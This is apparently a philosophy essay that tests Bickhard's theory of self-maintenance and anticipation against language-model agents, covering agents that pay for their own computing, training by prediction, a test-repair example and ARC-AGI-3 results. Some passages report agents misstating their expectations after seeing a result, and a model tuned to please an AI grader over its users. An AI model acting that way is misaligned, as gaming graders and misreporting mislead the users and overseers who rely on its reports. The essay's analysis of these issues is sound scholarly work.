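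As with the cold copper coil, we can test whether an agent's earnings help it persist by asking whether it would stop sooner without them. An agent that receives $30 every day regardless of what it earns would not, so its $50 of earnings do not help it persist. An agent that lives off a fixed sum would stop sooner without its earnings, even if they were small.

Dutch AI Agency's *Survival experiment* (2026) is an example of the second kind. It began with four coding agents sharing a wallet of about €100 and a budget of €1.50 a day, under the rule that they stop when the wallet is empty. It later had two agents and a budget of €1 a day. Halving the number of agents makes the money last longer, but it is self-maintenance only if the agents made the change, not their owner. In early May 2026 the wallet held about 114 units of a currency tied to the dollar. The balance is not evidence that the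 agents earned anything, because people can add money to the wallet.

Some agents find customers. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes an agent called Pip that emailed a philosopher at Google DeepMind when it was 12 days old, looking for freelance work to pay for its tokens. Bronsdon saw the email and commissioned an essay from Pip.

An agent that uses up resources does not maintain itself unless it can also replenish them. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent from a tiny neural network of 416 weights, which is not a language model. The system deducts a "metabolic cost" from the agent's balance in every cycle and stops the agent when the balance reaches zero. Suzuki has not yet given the agent a way to replenish its balance.

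*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment in which an agent produces two "child" agents when the digital coin attached to it becomes valuable enough, while agents that are unsuccessful in the market drop out. The coin's holders vote on what the children will be like. On Millikan's theory, enough selection of this kind could give later agents functions. For Bickhard, such selection would matter only if an agent's present activity helped to keep that agent running.

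### The whole service

A language model also belongs to a larger system that includes a company, its data centres, its staff and its users. Users pay for answers, and the company spends the money on electricity, replacement chips and wages so that it can provide more answers. Without this flow of money and labour, the service would soon stop. The larger system is recursively self-maintenant because the company can respond to changing conditions by raising its prices, dropping a product or training a new model.

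A language model can have a function for a self-maintenant company, just as an oven has one for a bakery. This does not make the model or the oven a self-maintenant system.

People also do much of the switching in a company, and they were recursively self-maintenant before they joined it. As agents make more of the decisions, the service may depend less on its staff for switching. Even then, the system maintaining itself would be the service, not the weights or any single run of the model.

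### Three negative verdicts

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that neither language models nor the agents built from them are autonomous agents. They apply three conditions, and a bacterium meets all of them. Individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and so to separate itself from its surroundings. Normativity requires the system's norms to come from this process. Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its interaction with the environment.

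They argue that a language model fails the first condition because people have to create and maintain it. They add that it is hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the input, the weights and the hardware. The model fails the second condition because it is not at risk of falling apart and because its developers chose the measure of error that sets its standards. It mostly fails the third because it only responds to prompts, although an agent that runs the model in a loop partly meets this condition.

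Each of these points is weaker for an agent like Automaton. It wakes up on a schedule without waiting for a user, and it stops running if nobody pays, but it can help to pay. It does not make its own server or weights, but Barandiaran and Almendros accept self-sustaining as an alternative to self-production. Bickhard does not require self-production either, since he counts a candle flame as self-maintaining.

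They also cite evidence about performance, writing that agents score far below people on tests of agency and that mistakes accumulate without supervision. Qu and colleagues gathered mixed evidence in April 2026. They report that agents wrote a C compiler of 100,000 lines with little human guidance, but that mistakes still built up over long tasks and leading agents completed only about 2.5 per cent of the projects in a test of freelance work. Either way, performance is poor evidence about self-maintenance, because something can maintain itself without being good at anything else, as a candle flame does.

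Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Jaeger argues that an organism's goal of staying alive comes from manufacturing itself, while an algorithm's goals always come from outside. A computer's hardware and software are also separate, and no program builds the processor that runs it, whereas a cell's genes encode the enzymes that read them.

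The point about goals partly applies to Automaton. It needs money whatever its instructions are, because its loop would stop if it could not pay for computing. But its response to that need follows rules that Conway Research wrote. The simulated chemical network in *The Challenge of Normativity* had the same gap between need and response, because its modellers added the tendency to seek food.

Bickhard can't easily give this difference much weight, because what he says about the lion with no ancestors implies that a switch can serve a function whatever its history, even if an engineer wrote it.

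Jaeger also argues that algorithms cannot cope with ambiguity, common sense or double meanings. Barandiaran and Almendros, who largely share his view of agency, report that language models can explain jokes and pass tests of common sense. Jaeger could call this mimicry, but then no performance would count as evidence against his view, and his case would rest only on self-manufacture and embodiment.

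Bishop and Nasuto use Bickhard's theory directly, combining it with the work of the biologist Robert Rosen, who held that in a living system the activity of the whole produces and maintains every component. Rosen's student Aloisius Louie developed a proof that a system has this kind of closure either completely or not at all. Bishop and Nasuto infer from this that adding parts to a machine can never gradually produce it. They use Bickhard's theory to explain why living systems have norms.

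The two theories do not fit together well. Bickhard criticises autopoiesis for being all or nothing, and he finds the simplest functions in a candle flame, which has no closure of Rosen's kind. If norms require only self-maintenance, a proof about closure does not rule out machines having them. If norms require closure, Bishop and Nasuto need an argument that Bickhard does not provide. Bishop and Nasuto also adopt the success reading of truth, which fails for the true beliefs of someone planning suicide.

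Bishop and Nasuto mainly argue against the claim that computation alone produces consciousness. They object that computation is a description that an observer applies to a physical system. Ryota Kanai replies that a mechanism's causal organisation does not depend on an observer. They answer that two systems could share that organisation while only one had a metabolism and anything at stake. Whoever is right, self-maintenance does not depend on describing anything as computation. Whether a payment keeps a server running is a matter of fact, as is whether a cold coil puts out a flame. Bishop and Nasuto also do not rule out that an artificial system with the right physical organisation could be conscious.

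### Organisation, habits and outside help

People who think software could maintain itself often say that organisation matters more than chemistry. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, defines living things by self-production, agency and open-ended adaptation, and sees no obvious reason why these could not exist inside a computer. Rosen argued that a program could never have the necessary closure, but Stepney notes that Rosen's readers disagree about what his work implies. Jaeger grants that software can emulate closure, though he doubts that the result would be alive. Stepney accepts that no virtual system yet meets all her requirements, but thinks some are arguably partly alive.

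Automaton can edit its own code while it runs, so the code shapes how the agent runs, and running can change the code. This falls short of closure of constraints, which would require the code to depend on the agent's edits for its production or repair. The edits may improve the code, but the file would stay as it is without them, whereas an enzyme breaks down and the cell has to replace it.

A better argument concerns habits. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that habits that sustain one another through use can form a new kind of individual above the level of metabolism. Someone who runs every morning finds it easier to run the next day, and the habit fades if they stop. An agent's weights do not change with use in this way, but its notes can. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, an agent's memory lasted for only three steps, so information survived longer only if the agent wrote it down again.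 If having the note in memory led the agent to rewrite it, the note helped to sustain itself.

A note that causes its own copying does persist through its own effects, but so does a chain letter. Barandiaran and Almendros have in mind a whole network of habits that makes up a person's identity and gives them goals, such as writing a good article. A single note has no such network around it. An agent with years of notes that shaped one another, and that it would lose if it stopped using them, would be a more serious candidate.

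Finally, organisms depend on conditions they did not create. A baby needs someone to feed it, and the bacterium *Buchnera* lives only inside insects. If outside help ruled out self-maintenance, neither would qualify, so Barandiaran and Almendros cannot exclude language models merely because people maintain them. A self-maintaining system must still contribute something itself. A baby breathes, digests its milk and cries when it is hungry, while a running model does nothing comparable to secure its electricity.

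### Where each system belongs

Applying Bickhard's definitions as he states them gives these results:

| System | What keeps it in existence | Does its own activity contribute? | Does it switch to stay in existence? | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Stable storage | No | No | With a rock |
| Running computation | Electricity | No | No | With a pumped chemical bath |
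| Agent with a guaranteed budget | Its operator's money | No | No, only to finish tasks | With a pumped chemical bath |
| Agent that must make its own money last | Computing that it pays for | Yes, by earning or saving | Yes | On the bacterium's rung, as a very simple case |
| Whole service | Revenue, electricity and labour | Yes | Yes | With other institutions |

Many agents fall between the third and fourth rows because their operators will keep paying only if the work is good. Good work then helps keep the agent running, as a flame's heat helps keep it burning. Such an agent reaches the bacterium's level only if it also changes what it does when its funding is at risk.

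The fourth verdict applies to an agent's running, not its files, as it did with the robot that returns to its charger. When the money runs out, the files remain, and a new payment can restart the agent. This does not stop the running from being self-maintenant, because a candle flame is self-maintenant even though someone can relight it.

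## Whether language models anticipate the outcomes of their own actions

In Bickhard's theory, a self-maintaining system represents something only if it is also ready for its own activity to go in certain ways and not in others. Learning by prediction may not give language models much of this readiness, because most of what they learn to predict is text that somebody else wrote.

### The passenger and the driver

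A passenger in a car may predict that the road will bend to the left, but this is only a prediction about what will come into view. The driver turns the wheel and is ready for the car to turn with it. If the road is icy and the car slides straight on, the driver was ready for the wrong result of their own action.

Bickhard uses this distinction to criticize predictive processing, the influential theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and corrects itself when the predictions are wrong. He agrees that anticipation is central to how brains work, but he thinks organisms mainly anticipate how their interactions will go rather than which inputs they will receive.

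Bickhard also objects to the theory's use of the word "error". In his view, a prediction error is only a difference between two signals, which the brain's dynamics tend to reduce, much as a hot pan and the air around it settle towards the same temperature, and something else has to make that difference a mistake. Some predictive theorists say that an organism's built-in expectations can replace goals and costs. Pain is a problem for them, because someone who correctly expects an injection to hurt makes no prediction error but may still avoid the next one. They could answer that the body has a built-in expectation of not being hurt. Bickhard replies that this brings back the costs that such expectations were supposed to replace.

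The contrast is less sharp than Bickhard makes it. In many versions of predictive processing, the brain moves the body to make its predictions come true, and some theorists now interpret the whole theory as an account of readiness for action. The driver's readiness also concerns inputs, such as the sight of the road swinging round, but it differs from the passenger's prediction because it depends on what the driver does.

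A predictor can easily get this dependence wrong. If people in a house turn up the heating on cold days, a high setting usually goes with a cold room. A model that has learned this pattern may treat its own turning of the dial as one more observation, and predict that turning it up will make the room cold. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a correction called a do-wrapper. The planning program first has the model predict what would happen with no action, then overwrites only the variables that the action sets, and has the model predict what follows. In the heating example, the program would overwrite the dial setting but not the room's temperature before the model continues.

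The planner tries out each available action in this way. It discards any it predicts will break a safety rule and picks the best of the rest, or defers if none are left. The planner resembles the frog with two flies, which has an indication for each fly, including the one it never catches.

### Training on someone else's text

In its first stage of training, a language model predicts each next token of an existing text, and its predictions don't change that text. If it gives the actual next token a probability of *p*, its error, usually called the loss, is −ln *p*. With the sentence "Elephants don't play chess", a model that gave "chess" a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6 and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, but the text continues with "chess" in both cases.

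It is hard to say what would violate such a prediction. If a model gives "chess" a one in a hundred chance, the appearance of "chess" doesn't contradict it. A loss above zero also doesn't mean that the probabilities were wrong. If half of all such sentences ended in "chess" and half in "football", a perfect model would give each word a probability of 0.5 and still have an average loss of about 0.7. Bickhard's complaint that these "errors" are only differences fits this case well.

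The training program computes the loss, which doesn't affect anything the model does while processing the sentence. The word "chess" does become part of the model's next input, so the model's internal states could register that the word was unlikely. But they would be registering an unexpected word in someone else's sentence, not an unexpected result of something the model did.

### Answering a prompt

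When a trained model answers a prompt, its output becomes part of the text it processes next. But the surrounding program picks each token using the model's own probabilities, so nothing outside the model can contradict the choice.

A longer stretch of text can still depart from its anticipated course, even when the model is interacting only with its own text. Suppose a model writes that an empire fell for three reasons, gives two, and has no plausible third. The opening words made a third reason likely, and they remain in the model's input, so the model can register the mismatch and write that there were only two.

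The user's reply could also violate an anticipation, for example if the model explained overdrafts when the user had asked about a river bank. But the model stops running when its answer is complete, so it does not stay ready for the reply. When the reply comes, the program gives the model the conversation so far. The reply can therefore violate an anticipation only if that anticipation survives in what the program has stored.

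### A test that should pass

An agent with tools gets results from something other than its own text. Suppose a hotel's online booking form rejects 29 February. An agent changes the code that checks dates, writes "this should pass now", and runs a test that books a room for 29 February 2028. The agent reports that the form works if the test returns "1 passed", or opens the error log if it returns "1 failed".

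The agent anticipates that the test will run and pass. Running the test also presupposes many things the agent never mentions, such as that the database is on and that the test uses the new code. A failed test violates the anticipation. The agent detects this without an outside observer, because the model that chose the command also reads the result and then chooses something different.

A critic might object that the agent was equally ready for both results. A three-line script could publish the repair after a pass and stop after a failure, and neither result would go against anything the script was set up to expect. We can say the agent anticipated the pass only if it was set up for a pass in particular, as it would be if it had already planned to publish the repair and email the hotel after the test. Those steps depend on a pass, and the agent would drop them after a failure.

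The words "this should pass now" do not by themselves show that the agent anticipates the outcome. Bickhard denies that utterances are true or false, and he would say that these words get their content from the people who use the language. In his theory, they matter only if they change what the agent is ready to do. To test this, an experimenter could keep the failed result and replace the words with "this will probably fail". If the agent behaved the same way, the original words made no difference.

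Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using agents that moved around simple grids described in text. They inserted the beginning of an agent's reasoning about one decision into another and forced the agent to choose an action. The actions followed the inserted reasoning. An agent's written reasoning can therefore control its actions, though reasoning about where to move differs from predicting a test result.

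The test can also mislead the agent, as galactose misleads a bacterium that cannot digest it. If the test simulates a desktop browser, it may pass while the form still fails on phones, and the agent then detects nothing that differs from what it anticipated. The test may also fail even though the repair works, because the database is not running.

An agent can also misreport its expectations after the event. A model that reads "1 failed" can easily write that it suspected as much. The method in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) prevents this. Before making a change, the agent writes down what that change alone should accomplish, and then lists specific ways it could fail. It gathers new evidence only after that. The paper compares this to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to a hypothesis before they collect data. The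 method makes the agent's expectation specific enough for the result to contradict it.

A language model can predict what a program will do without anticipating the outcome of its own action. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a language model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print, whether it will crash and what score it will get, before anyone runs it. The model sees the program, the data and the available computing time, but not the history of the agent's work, so it would make the same forecast no matter who wrote the program. The forecast becomes part of an anticipation only when an agent uses it to decide what to run.

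### Outcomes that change the weights

An agent that reads "1 failed" can change what it does for the rest of the task, but its weights stay the same. Reinforcement learning uses outcomes to change the weights. One common method runs the same task several times and compares each result with the average. Suppose an agent tries eight times to repair the form, scoring 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails, and six attempts pass. The average is 0.75. Each passing attempt scores 0.25 above the average, so the training program makes that attempt's tokens slightly more likely. Each failing attempt scores 0.75 below it, so the program makes that attempt's tokens less likely, pushing three times as strongly.

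The average works like an expectation, but it is part of the training program, and the agent cannot consult it during an attempt. The score also does not depend on what the agent predicted, so an outcome counts equally whether the agent was confident or doubtful. This method can therefore improve an agent's behaviour without the agent anticipating anything, just as rewarding a pigeon each time it pecks can strengthen the habit.

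*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) lists three methods, ECHO, PaW and DGS-WM, that also train the predictions, using the real results of an agent's actions as additional targets. The same weights therefore learn to choose an action and to predict its result. If such an agent gives "1 failed" a low probability and the test fails, the difference between prediction and result changes those weights. This is closer to learning from a violated anticipation than training on other people's text is, because the result came from the agent's own command. But the training program still computes the difference, so "the system" registers it only if that program counts as part of the system.

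Training can also teach an agent to write predictions without showing that it can foresee anything. In one method on the same list, the model DeepSeek V3.1 writes passages of "foresight" from recordings of earlier runs, including what happened next. The agent learns to imitate these passages, which were written in hindsight, so only tests on new tasks can show whether its own predictions are accurate.

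### How often the predictions are right

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measured the effect of training a model to predict how software and other environments will respond. When a model's reasoning contained an explicit prediction of what would happen next, that prediction was correct 69.9 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning and 78.3 per cent afterwards.

One task involved Postfix, a program that handles email. Before the training, the model predicted that Postfix works out where to send a message before it checks whether the recipient exists. Working from this assumption, it tried one fix after another until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that Postfix rejects unknown recipients first, and that changing the routing alone would therefore not work. It changed the setting for accepted recipients instead, which fixed the problem.

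The study treats the rise in accuracy as direct evidence that better prediction caused the model's better performance on tasks. The Postfix example supports this, but the figures alone do not, since the same training could have improved prediction and task performance separately. The figures also exclude steps where the model made no explicit prediction. The failed attempt at the Postfix task suggests another limit, since the model did not give up the false assumption behind its changes even though they kept failing and it could read the results.

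Accuracy scores of this kind do not measure whether agents notice their mistakes. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) used a separate judge to score predictions in two text-based simulated worlds, one of them a set of household tasks. The judge sees the agent's action, the predicted result and the real result, and marks the prediction wrong if it includes an event that did not happen. For example, an agent that only goes to a cupboard should not predict that the cupboard will be open. Because the judge is an outside observer, its verdicts would be the same whether the agent noticed all of its wrong predictions or none.

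Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's beliefs about the grid by asking it and by reading them from its internal states. They also inferred from its behaviour how much it values each action. They found that agents often had the relevant information more reliably than their behaviour showed, so some failures came from not using it. This fits Bickhard's distinction between contact and content. If a researcher can read the agent's position from its internal states, those states differentiate positions, but on Bickhard's theory they help to represent something only if they affect what the agent is ready to do.

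### Games that come without rules

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, makes agents learn from the effects of their own actions. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions. Nobody tells it what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win.

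The scoring rewards agents that need few actions. According to the Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the scoring counts every action an agent takes on a level, whether to explore the game or to carry out a plan, and compares the total with a human baseline. An agent that tried things at random might eventually finish a level, but it would score badly.

Every leading model scored below 1 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 launched. The best result was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 per cent by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and 100 per cent, according to Faisal's *ARC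 Prize 2026* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports the 100 per cent score.

These scores are good evidence that agents now anticipate the results of their actions, at least in games. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It could hardly have done this without working out what its moves would do.

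Some of the agents also check their predictions. ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra playing a maze game with guards and moving patrols, in a setup that let it write and run programs. It wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to model the patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what it observed. The agent used this fourth program to detect its own errors.

Zeng and colleagues build such checks into their setup, Schema. The model writes a game's rules as a program, tests that program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. On the public games, Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent without changing the model's weights. Part of the rise may come from replays, because the model retried any game on which it had scored below 80, with more reasoning, and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked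 ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 per cent, and its weights were not updated on the test games either. The agent kept what it learned about each game in its files and in the text it was processing.

An agent's performance can depend heavily on what it retains between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's results on two setups. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup, but Sol solved all six levels on the adapted one.

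One possible explanation is that when the program discards the agent's reasoning after each move, it also discards any prediction in that reasoning, so the agent cannot compare the prediction with the result. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the adapted setup still raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none". Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a fuller record of earlier work.

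The games also make errors unusually easy to detect. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one failed prediction shows that the agent has got the rules or the situation wrong. By contrast, a website test may fail one minute and pass the next because of a slow connection.

### Accounts that do not require self-maintenance

Most philosophers who attribute content to language models do not ask whether the models maintain themselves. Millière (2026) traces the arguments about these models to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

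In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from what language models observably do, and argue that models literally answer questions and make suggestions. They then infer mental states from these actions, using plausible connections between mental capacities. Answering a question implies knowing something, for example, and knowing implies believing. They conclude that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think the fact that a model "just" predicts tokens is no more relevant than the fact that a brain "just" consists of firing neurons. On their view, the agent repairing the booking form believed that the test would pass and then discovered that this belief was false.

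Cappelen and Dever's argument depends mostly on its first step. A smoke alarm reports a fire in some sense, but nobody infers that it has beliefs. If literally answering a question requires beliefs, a sceptic will deny that models do it. If it does not, we cannot infer that models have beliefs from the fact that they answer questions. Cappelen and Dever can reply that we should take the ordinary description literally unless someone gives a good reason not to, and that models do far more than smoke alarms. But even if models do have beliefs, this argument does not explain what gives those beliefs their content, which is the question Bickhard's theory addresses.

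In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière try to explain how a language model's vectors, or lists of numbers, could be about the world and not just about other words. Like Millikan, they give a teleosemantic answer, which bases content on a history of selection or learning. When people rate a model's answers for accuracy, further training favours internal states that help the model describe the world accurately. Those states thereby acquire the function of carrying information about the world. Mollo and Millière think that training on text alone can sometimes have the same result, in limited domains where tracking the world is the best way to predict the text.

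The teleosemantic account can explain how the agent's anticipation could be false. If reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for passing tests, it favoured states that tracked whether tests would pass. Such a state is false if it occurs and the test fails, even if the agent does nothing to keep itself running. Awkwardly, the account also implies that these states are about whether the test will pass, not whether the form works. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If training on graded work produced that tendency, a teleosemantic theorist may have to say that some of the model's states are about the grader.

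The agent can compare its anticipation with the test result, much as the controller compares its two speed indicators. Bickhard would object, as he does to Millikan, that the agent cannot consult the history that gives its states their content, but it can make this comparison without doing so.

Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that the behaviour of language models depends partly on the kind of representation-based processing found in biological cognition. Bickhard could accept many of the findings behind this conclusion and still deny that they settle whether the models have representations, because a state can track something and guide behaviour without any norm by which it could be false. On one view, drawing on Dretske, real intelligence requires representations, so resolving the dispute would also decide whether language models are intelligent. Others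 think it more useful to judge intelligence by how flexibly a system learns and how many examples it needs, which researchers can measure without first agreeing on a theory of content.

### A failed test with nothing at stake

Suppose the operator guarantees the budget of the agent repairing the booking form. The agent expected the test to pass, but it failed, and the agent registered the failure. Whether anything was false for the agent depends on which reading of failure one adopts.

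The success reading makes truth depend on persistence, but nothing this agent does helps it persist, since it would have kept running whatever the result. Its anticipation was therefore not false as opposed to true, because a passing test would not have made it true either. An agent that has to earn its budget can benefit from its work, but then the success reading gets some cases wrong. If the hotel pays because the test passed, even though the form is still broken, the success reading counts the agent's expectation that the form would work as true.

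On the course reading, an anticipation is right if the interaction would go as anticipated. The agent was ready for the test to pass, but the test was going to fail, so its anticipation was wrong regardless of who paid for the electricity. The gas boiler that waits for a flame can be wrong in the same way, though the agent can be wrong about far more. Bickhard could exclude both cases by adding that the norm must come from the system's own persistence. The failed test would then be an error for the hotel and not for the agent.

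Two agents with the same weights, notes and instructions could run the same test at the same moment, one with a guaranteed budget and the other having to earn its own. Both read "1 failed" and open the error log. With the addition, Bickhard's theory implies that only the second agent was mistaken, yet this makes no difference to how either agent deals with the failure. Bickhard should find this uncomfortable, since he rejected the etiological account partly because it gave two identical lions different functions that had no effect on what they did.

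Bickhard can reply that the lions differ only in their past, whereas the agents differ in what will happen to them. If the repairs keep failing, one agent will run out of money and stop, and the other will not. But this causal difference lies entirely in the payment arrangements. If a well-wisher secretly promised to pay the second agent's bills forever, its anticipations could no longer be false for it, even though its predictions and its way of checking them would be the same. This is less of a problem for a lion. Even if a zoo feeds it whatever it does, it still has to breathe and digest, and many processes in its body still depend on one another.

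Later steps in the agent's activity also depend on its earlier anticipations being accurate. For example, publishing the repair will go well only if the agent was right about the test. Bickhard uses this kind of dependence to explain how a heart can have a function even when it stops, but his explanation applies only within a system that maintains itself. He could say that the agent's steps depend on one another only because of the task, and that the norm therefore belongs to whoever set the task. Vehkavaara would answer that it does not matter where a system's goals come from.

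Vehkavaara's position is stronger here, because the accuracy of a prediction depends on the actual result, not on which result the instructions count as success. If the hotel told the agent to make the test fail, failure would be the desired result, but an agent that predicted a pass would still be wrong when the test failed. Bickhard is right that the instructions give the agent no interest of its own in being accurate. But to conclude that the agent cannot be wrong, he also needs the claim that a prediction can be false for a system only if the system has such an interest. The course reading by itself does not support that claim.
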